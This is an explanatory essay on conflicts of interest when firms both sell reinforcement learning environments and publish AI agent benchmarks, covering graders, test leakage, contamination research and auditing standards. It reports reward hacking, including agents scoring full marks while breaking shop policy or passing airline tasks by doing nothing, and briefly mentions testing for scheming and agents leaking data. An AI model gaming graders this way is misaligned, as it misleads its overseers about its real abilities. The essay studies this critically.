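# Conflicts of interest when one organization both trains and certifies AI agents

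## Training, testing and certifying an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Developers, the companies that train agents, do part of that training in environments, which are simulated workplaces with software, data and a set of available actions. In each environment, a grader scores what the agent did. The grader can be a set of tests, a rubric or another AI model. Evaluators, the organizations that test agents and report the results, also use environments. Some firms now both sell developers material for training agents and publish evaluations of agents in the same field. Such a dual-role firm can have customers among the companies it scores, and it may have helped to make the agents it ranks highest. Accounting, credit rating and product testing have each faced some version of this arrangement, and they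 have not all handled it in the same way.

### One training step

Customer support is a good example because one environment for it is fully public, including its checks. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy on returns, exchanges and cancellations, and 15 tools for reading or changing the shop's database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

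In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she must choose between the return and the exchange. She is instructed to ask for both amounts and take whichever option saves more money. The correct outcome is a refund for the bottle.

When the conversation ends, the grader makes two checks. It compares the database with the correct final state, in which the only change is the return of that one bottle and its refund to Davis's credit card. It also searches the agent's messages for 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts Davis asked about. Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the score is their product. An agent that refunds the bottle correctly but never mentions 41.64 scores zero, the same as one that refunds the wrong item.

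Training adds a step that changes the agent itself. Suppose the agent attempts Davis's task eight times and succeeds three times. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the choices in the three successful attempts become more likely. Repeating this over many tasks is called reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, explain that some of the algorithms work by comparing attempts at the same task. With these algorithms, the model would learn nothing from eight failures or eight successes. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

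The agent learns whatever earns a 1, which is not always what the shop wants. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks while breaking the shop's policy, for instance by issuing the return before the customer has confirmed it. Training on that grader would reinforce careless attempts along with careful ones. The problem is worse in *τ-bench*'s airline tasks. In some of them, the right answer is to refuse a refund on a non-refundable ticket, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Earning a high score without doing the intended task is known as reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a good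 environment.

### The same environment as a test

A test works like training without the weight update. The agent attempts the tasks, the grader scores each attempt, and the evaluator reports the average. When tested this way in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.

This overlap is common. Barber and Denain list benchmarking as one of three main uses of an environment, along with reinforcement learning and collecting successful attempts for the model to imitate. One startup employee told them that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Ocarina, which sells environments, claims in its blog post *Evals and RL environments are the same thing* (2026) that the two products differ by a single parameter in the output format. Ocarina has an interest in that claim because it markets one tool that produces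 both, but academic work supports it. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a training set of customer-service tasks and a test on τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. *MUA-RL* (2025), which trains agents to use tools while talking with a user, reports results on both versions.

Training and testing should use different tasks. An agent that has practiced on a test task may pass because it learned that task, so a sound evaluator keeps a held-out test, made up of tasks that appear in no training material. The public supply of test tasks is small. *τ-bench* has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and *τ²-bench* adds 114 on telecom support. Two years after *τ-bench* was released, *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well graders work, still drew on the same 115 retail tasks.

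Even when a grader works by comparing databases, human judgment enters earlier, when someone builds the test. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions by hand. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed every task it rarely or never solved. This is good quality control, but it required a person to decide, for each of those tasks, whether the low score meant the task was hard or broken.

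The evaluator also uses judgment in choosing which number to publish. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight attempts. At least one attempt succeeds in 27 of those pairs, and both succeed in 15. The evaluator can therefore correctly report either a 96% chance that at least one of two tries succeeds (a measure called pass@k, here with k = 2) or a 54% chance that both succeed (pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced because customer service has to work every time).

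### What counts as a certificate

Professional product testers use a stricter vocabulary than people who test AI. Much of it comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international bodies, ISO and IEC. The terms are easiest to tell apart using the earlier shop example.

Running an agent through the 115 retail tasks and measuring its success rate is an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyzes an AI system or the organization behind it. If the evaluator publishes the result so that readers can compare agents, it has issued a rating. An audit gathers evidence on whether someone meets requirements that were fixed beforehand. For example, an auditor might go through the developer's training records to check a claim that none of the 115 tasks were in them. Certification is a formal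 statement by an outside body that the agent meets a stated standard, such as one that forbids refunds without the customer's consent. In accreditation, an authoritative body formally recognizes that the certifier or the testing laboratory is competent and impartial.

Most published scores of AI agents appear on leaderboards (public tables that rank agents) or in reports, and few are issued as formal certificates. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains that a test produces information about whether a product meets its requirements, but someone still has to review that information, reach a decision and sign a statement. GPT-4o's 61% came with no such statement, and nobody had said what percentage a shop should require.

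Assessments also differ in who carries them out. ISO/IEC call an assessment first-party when the product's provider does it, second-party when a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product does it, and third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A developer that reports its own test results is a first party, and a retailer that tries out an agent before buying it is a second party. If a contractor runs the tests on the developer's behalf and under its control, ISO/IEC still count the work as first-party.

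The ISO/IEC definitions alone don't settle how to classify a firm that both trains and certifies AI agents. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organization's control or authority. They define impartiality separately as objectivity about the outcome, which can mean freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A firm that sells training environments to a developer does not normally take orders from that developer, so it could reasonably call itself independent and still not be impartial. One could even argue that it belongs closer to the first party, since ISO/IEC's examples of first parties include a product's designers, and training environments shape what an agent does.

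Evaluators with no training business also depend on developers. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers who allow more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, and they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Conflict of interest as a risk

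*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine by the National Academies in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest may unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate assessment. Secondary interests include revenue, reputation and good relations with developers, which are legitimate unless they outweigh accuracy. The conflict exists whether or not a secondary interest influences anyone. Finding one is therefore, in the National Academies' words, "a judgment about the situation" and not about the person in it, although in everyday speech the term is close to an accusation.

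According to the National Academies, most people who rely on a professional's decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and those who can may find out only after the harm is done. The National Academies make this point in reply to professionals, who often object that people should look at their work instead of their finances. It applies even more to agent testing, because a held-out test works only while its tasks stay secret, and readers of a score therefore usually cannot inspect the test behind it.

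There is some experimental evidence that the risk is real even among trained professionals. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. In further experiments with non-auditors, the bias carried over into participants' private estimates even though the researchers paid them to be accurate, so the participants apparently believed their own slanted figures.

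An eight-point gap is modest, and Moore and colleagues chose the problems for their ambiguity. Whether Davis got the right refund is unambiguous, but deciding whether a task that every agent fails is broken, or which success measure belongs in the headline, is closer to the judgments those auditors had to make.

Accountants have the most developed list of ways such influence arises. Their international code of ethics, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025), lists five threats. By IESBA's count, more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to the code. It does not bind AI evaluators, but its categories are easy to apply to them. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

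| Threat | What could go wrong | Example from agent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways the assessor's judgment | An evaluator softens a report on a developer that is about to renew a contract for training environments |
| Self-review | The assessor fails to judge earlier work by its own firm properly | A firm tests an agent with a grader that its own staff wrote for training, and overlooks the grader's flaw |
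| Advocacy | The assessor promotes a client's position until its objectivity suffers | A firm helps a developer to market an agent as the safest available, then ranks that agent against its rivals |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the assessor too sympathetic | Testers who have worked with a developer's engineers for a year accept their excuse for a failed task without rerunning it |
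| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the assessor from being objective | A developer hints that an evaluator will lose early access to new models if a low score appears |

IESBA requires accountants to identify such threats and judge how serious they are. If a threat is serious, they must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. Auditors must also be independent both in mind and in appearance. Independence of mind is the ability to reach a conclusion free of compromising influences. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable, informed outsider to conclude that the auditor's objectivity had suffered. A firm that both trains and certifies AI agents might have scrupulous staff who are independent in mind but still lack independence in appearance.

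When a firm both trains and certifies AI agents, its published scores can be distorted in three ways. First, its test may include tasks it sold for training, or similar ones. Second, if the firm wrote the grader used in training, its evaluation may have the same blind spots. These two problems can occur even when everyone involved is honest and nobody is thinking about revenue. Third, payments from a developer can affect what the firm is willing to find and publish about that developer.

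## Firms that sell training environments and publish scores

At least six companies sell material for training agents and also publish agent tests or scores: Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Patronus AI, Toloka and Snorkel AI. Mercor, Surge and Scale grew by supplying AI developers with human expertise and labeled data, while Patronus began by testing models.

### Mercor

Mercor recruits lawyers, bankers, doctors and other professionals to write tasks that developers use in training. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In the first half of 2026 it took in $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarized in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

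Mercor also ranks its customers' agents. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025) announced a test based on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Foody is Mercor's chief executive. Professionals spent five to ten days creating each "world", which consists of the documents, emails and other files of an invented project. They then wrote tasks set in that world and a rubric for each task. A language model uses the rubrics to grade the agent's finished work. In late 2026, the ranking on Mercor's home page, *Frontier data for frontier AI*, had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 84.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. All three agents came from Mercor's customers, but this is little evidence of favoritism, because Mercor says that the top five AI labs all use it.

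Mercor sells training tasks under the same name as its test, APEX Agents. Its catalog of ready-made training sets, *Off-the-shelf data*, lists 2,620 of these tasks, of which 1,950 cover finance, consulting and law. According to Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the training tasks in those fields have the same form as the public test tasks but share no worlds or prompts with them. The catalog also includes sets named after other organizations' tests, such as 10,000 tasks under the name TerminalBench and 3,558 under BrowseComp. Mercor's training material could therefore also affect rankings that Mercor does not publish.

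Mercor gives conflicting information about whether the test behind its leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, is public. The company states on the leaderboard page that the entire dataset is open source, but further down it states that the full task set stays private so that nobody can train models on it. The first statement is probably current, since Mercor wrote in September 2026 that all 480 test tasks and their files were public. The second may date from the launch, when only 90 tasks were public. The difference matters because outsiders can rerun a public test to check the published scores, but developers can also train on it.

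Mercor presents its double role as a strength. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) announced $750 million in new funding and wrote that AI labs and other businesses draw on "the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure." This argument has some merit. While Mercor and SkyRL, a reinforcement learning project, were preparing a training run on APEX-Agents tasks, they found that a PowerPoint tool returned nothing even when it worked. Fixing such faults and adding a few aids for the agent raised an untrained model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%. Mercor said it would use what it learned to improve the test. An evaluator that never trained anything might have taken longer to find those faults.

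Mercor now offers to evaluate agents for businesses that want to use them. If a law firm asks which agent handles the firm's contracts best, Mercor may have to compare products made by Mercor's own largest customers.

### Surge AI and Scale AI

Surge AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as partners in a job advertisement, *RL Environments Architect*. It also publishes EnterpriseBench, a group of tests that began with CoreCraft, a simulated seller of computer hardware. Surge ran 15 models on customer support tasks in CoreCraft, and the best three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all scored under 35%. In the blog post reporting these scores, Surge also described training an open model, GLM 4.6, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks and measuring its improvement on 150 others, which were not part of the leaderboard. Surge thus disclosed that it used the same simulated company to rank models and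 to train one.

Surge AI has continued to publish rankings. In October 2026, its *DAYJOB* added 50 tax assignments, which an agent passes only if it meets at least 95% of the rubric's criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 10.8%. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Surge created another public test of frontier models, AdvancedIF, with Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds such models itself.

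Some of Surge AI's revenue depends on scores. *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* describes a "Trusted Program" in which developers can train on a full dataset, evaluate the resulting model and pay only if it improves "the metrics that matter." Surge does not specify the metrics. If a developer chose one of Surge's own tests, the result would determine whether Surge gets paid.

Scale AI made the strongest claims of independence. *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) introduced rankings in coding, mathematics, instruction following and languages, and described the company as a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs." Those labs were also buying its data. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, with considerable spending from all of those labs. Scale was independent in that no lab controlled it, but its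 impartiality was open to question.

Scale AI kept its test prompts private to prevent leakage, and it funded the leaderboards itself. A developer can record prompts when an evaluator sends them to its model, so Scale normally ranked a model only if its developer had not encountered the prompts before. It allowed exceptions for major launches, but grayed out those entries and noted the risk. These rules make it harder to train on the test prompts, but they do not restrict the sale of similar tasks as training data.

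### Patronus AI, Toloka and Snorkel AI

Two former Meta researchers founded Patronus AI in 2023. The company became known for evaluation, partly through FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' regulatory filings. It now builds replicas of websites and internal company systems where agents can practice. The Next Web's *Patronus AI raises $50M to stress-test AI agents* (2026) reports that Glenn Solomon, a Patronus investor, said virtually every frontier AI lab is a customer.

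A published test can become training material. In *Introducing Generative Simulators*, Patronus AI says that training teams at all the major labs now use FinanceBench as an environment. It presents this as a success, and in the same sentence calls FinanceBench the standard for evaluating agents in finance. If the labs do train on FinanceBench, a high score is now weak evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar filings.

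In *Evaluate your model, know where you stand*, Toloka offers to sell developers "unbiased, reproducible scores" on hidden tests. It also licenses ready-made training environments in more than ten fields and builds custom ones that the customer owns outright. Toloka's explanation of why hidden tests matter includes a description of its training environments, which suggests that the two products have a similar design. The company buying a score is often the one whose model Toloka is scoring.

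Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments* offers simulated insurance and finance companies for both evaluation and training, each with thousands of tasks in the style of *τ-bench*. Snorkel advertises that today's leading models, which it does not name, score below 40% at the top difficulty level. It also promises, "If your agent succeeds here, it performs in production." This resembles a certification claim, but Snorkel gives no standard or pass mark.

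All six firms present their tests or scores without saying which of the developers they test buy their training material. They do disclose some general information about their other business.

| Firm | Developers among its customers | What it discloses beside its tests or scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others | It licenses training tasks |
| Surge AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | It has trained a model in the CoreCraft environment |
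| Scale AI | All the large AI labs until mid-2025 | It funds the leaderboards and works as an evaluator for leading labs |
| Patronus AI | Virtually every frontier lab, according to an investor | It builds environments with model developers |
| Toloka | "Leading AI teams", which it does not name in its text | It licenses and builds training environments |
| Snorkel AI | Not named | Its environments serve for both evaluation and training |

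### Prices and incentives

Most of the demand is for training, with an estimated 10 to 20 training requests for every benchmark request. That ratio doesn't measure spending, but the prices suggest why a firm would care about training customers. In interviews from around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain found that contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task could in rare cases cost $20,000. A replica of a simple website cost about $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack about $300,000.

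Newer figures show a wider range of prices and a much larger market. In a mid-2026 Sequoia Capital talk, *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody said that Mercor's tasks cost from $50 to $10,000. He gave $2,000 as an example for legal work and said that certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, that many tasks would bring in $100 million a month from one customer, about as much as Mercor's average monthly revenue from all customers in the first half of the year. The largest orders are presumably rare or for much cheaper tasks. Smaller sellers are growing too. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue teaching AI* (Shao, December 2026) reports on a company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices.

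Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to an environment or task cost four or five times as much as a non-exclusive license. A seller with more than five interested customers would therefore earn more by selling the same material to all of them. Foody told the Sequoia audience that it makes no sense for ten labs each to build their own version. For its most important customers, however, Mercor has "siloed and fully exclusive" teams. This protects those customers from one another, but it would not by itself separate the people who build training tasks from those who run the leaderboard.

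Foody said that customers want to be "at the frontier on a given leaderboard," and that Mercor works backward from what that is worth to them to decide how many tasks they need and what to charge. A firm that also publishes a leaderboard can therefore increase demand for its training tasks, without changing anyone's score, by persuading developers and their customers that the leaderboard matters.

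A firm that sells training environments and publishes scores has some reasons not to flatter its customers. It benefits when current agents do badly, because low scores show developers what they still need to buy. Surge and Snorkel both advertise how poorly leading models do in their environments. A firm that sells to nearly every leading developer would also risk losing the others if it favored one and they found out. The subtler temptation is to test the skills for which it already sells training tasks, so that customers who buy them can see their scores rise.

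A firm has more reason to play favorites when one customer is worth much more to it than the others. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* says Anthropic appears to be the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, spending on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor expects to depend less on such customers. 茄子 writes that the company forecasts that foundation-model companies will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese developers.

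### Ownership and funding

An evaluator's ownership or funding can also create a conflict of interest. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). Nonvoting shares limit Meta's formal control over Scale, but Meta still has a financial interest in a company that ranks Meta's models against competitors' models.

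Several of those rivals then mostly stopped buying from Scale. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* says that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025 before it pulled back. According to SemiAnalysis, the customers wanted to keep Meta from learning which data they demanded most. Orders for training data can reveal what a developer plans to improve next, so the customers had reason to leave even if they trusted Scale's rankings. Their departure reduced Scale's dependence on the developers it ranks, just as one of them became a part owner.

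In September 2025 Scale launched another ranking, SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of users in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). User votes leave Scale less room for judgment than an expert rubric would, but Scale still decides who can vote and how to count the votes.

FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, is the best-known case of a conflict of interest over funding. Epoch AI recruited more than 70 mathematicians to write hundreds of original problems, and it continues to test models on them. OpenAI paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not disclose this when it published the benchmark in November 2024, but did in December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. Epoch later conceded that it should have been more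 open with the mathematicians. It said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set from OpenAI as a check.

Epoch was not selling training environments, but OpenAI, which paid for the test, could see most of the answers before its own model was tested. Outsiders had to rely on a verbal promise that they could not verify. Despite the funding, Epoch published an unwelcome result in April 2025, reporting a score of about 10% for the public version of o3. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap between their scores does not show that OpenAI had trained on the test.

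### Evaluators that sell other products

Some evaluators sell developers products other than training material. Apollo Research sells a tool for monitoring agents and also tests frontier models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and sells services based on that research. Anthropic, whose models Goodfire might study, is one of Goodfire's investors.

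These businesses may create a different bias from selling environments. An evaluator that sells a monitoring tool could gain from alarming results, because a customer who reads about a deceptive agent has more reason to buy the tool. The evaluator could also soften a report to keep a developer as a customer. But a monitoring tool doesn't give the developer practice on tasks like those in the test, so leakage is less of a concern than with Mercor or Surge.

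### Capability scores and safety ratings

Dual-role firms mostly publish capability scores, such as how often an agent produces an acceptable legal memo or tax return. An inflated capability score can lead a business to buy the wrong agent or trust it with too much. Safety ratings cover different behavior, such as whether an agent would help with a cyberattack or evade supervision, and a developer may want a low score on some of these tests. Evidence that selling environments raises office-work scores would therefore not show that it distorts safety ratings.

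Capability and safety evaluations sometimes overlap. In CoreCraft, Surge AI saw agents issue unjustified refunds and leak personal information into the wrong channels, which are small-scale safety problems as well as customer support failures. In *Research to Advance AI*, Scale Labs explicitly advertises benchmarks for "frontier, agentic, and safety capabilities." Liu (2026) writes in *Introducing Scale Labs* that leading labs have cited the company's SEAL benchmarks in their system cards, the reports on testing and risks that developers publish with new models. Other developers can therefore use scores from a company that Meta partly owns when they report on the safety of their own models.

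### Evidence of altered scores

No documented case shows any of these firms altering a score to win training sales. The Scale customers left over confidentiality, and the FrontierMath dispute was about access and disclosure. Two rankings are slight evidence against favoritism. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a data breach in spring 2026 and had not resumed it by late July, according to 茄子. Mercor's leaderboard later ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 third in management consulting, with 63.1%. In 2026, the top five on Scale Labs' SEAL Showdown included models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Meta.

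Two rankings cannot rule out smaller distortions, though. The auditors whom Moore and colleagues studied differed by only eight percentage points, and a bias of that size would be hard to see in one firm's published scores. APEX-Agents would be the easiest place to look for one, because Mercor has published its 480 tasks and the software for running them. Outsiders cannot check Scale's or Toloka's private tests this way.

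## How sold training material can raise a published score

Selling training tasks can change the ranking a firm publishes even if the firm reports every score accurately. A developer that trains its agent on tasks resembling the firm's test will usually get a higher score, whether or not the agent has become more useful elsewhere. Leakage is the general term for any route by which test tasks, or tasks very similar to them, get into the training of an agent that the firm later tests.

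### From identical tasks to similar ones

The Mei Davis task from *τ-bench* shows how closely training material might match a test. An agent might have trained on that exact task, or on a reworded version in which another customer has to choose between returning a lamp and exchanging two rugs. It might have served other customers at the same shop, and so learned the shop's tools and its limit of one return or exchange per order. Or it might have practiced at a different shop built by the same designers, who tend to set similar traps and grade similarly.

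A "held-out" label means that the exact test task was kept out of training, but it may not mean that anything else was. Surge AI and Mercor both use the label for tests in their training experiments, but they separate the tasks differently. Surge AI's *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) splits CoreCraft's tasks at random into a training set and a test set, whereas Mercor also uses different worlds for training and testing.

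| What the agent practiced on | Surge's random split | Mercor's separate worlds |
|---|---|---|
| The identical task | Excluded | Excluded |
| A reworded version of it | Not necessarily excluded | Not necessarily excluded, since the same problem could recur under new names |
| Other tasks in the same simulated company | Allowed | Excluded |
| Tasks by the same authors in the same format | Allowed | Allowed |

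Mercor's separation is stricter, but its training tasks still take the same form as its test tasks. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 256 professionals from Mercor's own marketplace contributed to the test. The test's 33 worlds share nine applications, such as mail, chat and spreadsheets, and each task has a rubric of about four pass-or-fail criteria.

Developers can search their training data for test tasks, but these searches mainly compare wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one of the more thorough checks. It compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including *τ²-bench*'s retail and airline tasks, and looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The check covered the instructions but not the reference answers or scoring criteria, so it would miss a training task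 that was graded in the same way as a test item but had different instructions.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer has bought training material that covers a share *q* of the test tasks. Its agent passes a fraction *a* of the uncovered tasks and a larger fraction *b* of the covered ones. The published score is then

score = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

If an agent passes 40% of the tasks its training material doesn't cover (*a*) and 70% of those it does (*b*), and the material covers 30% of the test (*q*), its score is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 70%, or 49%. The material has added *q*(*b* − *a*), or nine percentage points. A rival that bought nothing and passes 45% of all the tasks would rank lower, even though it does better on tasks that neither agent has practiced. If the rival bought the same material and also gained nine points, the ranking would be correct, but both scores would still overstate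 how well the agents would perform for a business whose work resembles the uncovered tasks.

A reader who sees only the 49% cannot work out *a*, *b* or *q*. A dual-role firm has both the test and the sales records, so it could estimate *q* for each customer. It could also publish a separate score for the uncovered tasks, if its contracts let it disclose that much about what a customer bought.

The formula treats *a* as the score the agent would have had without the purchase. This is reasonable if the agent only memorized some answers, but not if practice on the covered tasks also raises its score on the uncovered ones.

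### Evidence on identical and reworded tasks

The clearest case is training on the test itself. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The clean copy trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and averaged 42.5% on six tests, mostly of mathematics. The contaminated copy trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of all six tests, and averaged 53.3%. Contamination raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 21.7% to 40%, but the score on the 2023 AMC stayed at 77.5%. Training a copy on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average more, to 61.2%.

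Identical tasks can also get into training by accident. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, an open model, contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic, and has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the error only because Olmo's training data are public, unlike those of the leading commercial models.

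Spiesberger and colleagues generated reworded versions of 125 problems, half of the multi-step reasoning test MuSR, and trained Olmo 3 on them. The model had scored 66.0% before training. Afterward it scored between 85.7% and 87.5% on the original versions of those problems, and between 86.0% and 87.9% on the other half of the test, for which it had seen no reworded versions.

In the formula, *a* and *b* had become nearly equal, and both had risen by about 20 points. An auditor who compared covered tasks with uncovered ones would have found no difference and could have concluded that nothing had leaked. Yet Olmo's score on a separate test of detective stories hardly changed, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to MuSR. This evidence is weak because Olmo was close to guessing on that test both before and after.

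The effect was smaller but still substantial when reworded problems made up only 5% of the training data. Three models trained this way scored about 10 or 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than copies trained on clean data. Standard filters would have done little to prevent this. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on reworded tasks they had found in Olmo's data, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

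Other tests gave less consistent results. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one set lowered the score. Training on reworded versions of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, also raised the score on a different coding test from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like real learning. In all of these tests, a model answers a question or writes a short program. The study did not cover reinforcement learning environments.

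### Practice in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment on agents in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They trained two small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time: an online shop, a search task, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They tested each trained model in all five. The larger model's score rose by an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and by about three in the other four.

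Training in the shop raised the model's score there by 57.9 points and its scores in other environments by an average of 4.8. Training in the grid world cut its shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Gains did carry over to new tasks in the same environment. After the model practiced only on easy shop tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

A random split within one simulated company could therefore show a very large gain that mostly disappears at another company. The size of the difference may not be the same in commercial environments, which are richer than these five, or with larger models. Xi and colleagues also got better overall results by training in several environments, which is similar to what developers do when they buy from several vendors.

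An organization that designs both the training tasks and the test tasks also decides how similar they are. *GDPevo* (2026), a test of whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in each business environment. It warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only reflect "template reuse." If the two sets have nothing in common, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent cannot learn. A vendor that wants to advertise its training material has to choose a point between these extremes, and a closer match will usually produce a higher score.

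### The vendors' training experiments

In Surge's training run on CoreCraft, for example, the training tasks closely matched the test tasks. Both used the same 23 tools and the same database of more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other records. Mehta and colleagues report that after one pass through the training tasks, GLM 4.6's pass rate rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, or about 17 more tasks out of 150. This put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.49%.

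Mercor has reported a series of experiments with APEX-Agents. In the earliest, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, supplied 874 tasks in 50 worlds to the company Applied Compute, which used them to train GLM 4.6. The share of test tasks that the model passed on one attempt nearly doubled overall from 3.8%, a gain of less than four percentage points, and tripled in corporate law.

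A month later the effect on Mercor's leaderboard was much larger. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a newer model, GLM-4.7, rose from 17th place to fourth overall and came first in corporate law after Applied Compute trained it on almost 2,000 Mercor tasks. This is the clearest example so far of a dual-role firm's training material moving a model up the same firm's ranking. Mercor announced the connection as an advertisement for its data.

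In September 2026, Mercor published a training run with its script and the trained models, so outsiders can examine it in more detail. Training on 1,928 related tasks in consulting, banking and law raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 16.11% to 27.29%. The training and test tasks used separate worlds and prompts, so Mercor wrote that there was "no contamination."

Before training the large model, Mercor trained a smaller one with several settings, scored each version on the 480 test tasks, and used the results to choose the large model's settings. No test task entered the training data, but the test was no longer completely held out because Mercor used its scores to make training decisions. The bias is probably small, since Mercor was choosing among only a few settings and each seemed sensible on other grounds.

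### Skill or fit to the test

One explanation for these gains is that the agents became better at office work, and the records of what they did are good evidence for this. In one of the January tasks, a lawyer's agent had to check whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The untrained model treated the payments as matching the ownership stakes and wrote a professional-looking memo with the wrong conclusion. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the payments with short programs and found that one shareholder had received too much. In the February study, the share of attempts in which the model ran code rose from 19% to 98%, and the average number of steps fell from 72 to 43.

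The other explanation, which fits some of the same evidence, is that the agents learned how Mercor's and Surge's tests work. An agent that has practiced in 50 Mercor worlds knows to search the mail and the file system before it answers, and it knows roughly what a rubric will require. GLM-4.7's final answers became about three times as long after training, partly because the untrained model often replied only that it could not find the right files. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) also found that APEX-Agents rewarded hedged answers. They revised its tasks and grading in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, but all of the training results above predate that revision.

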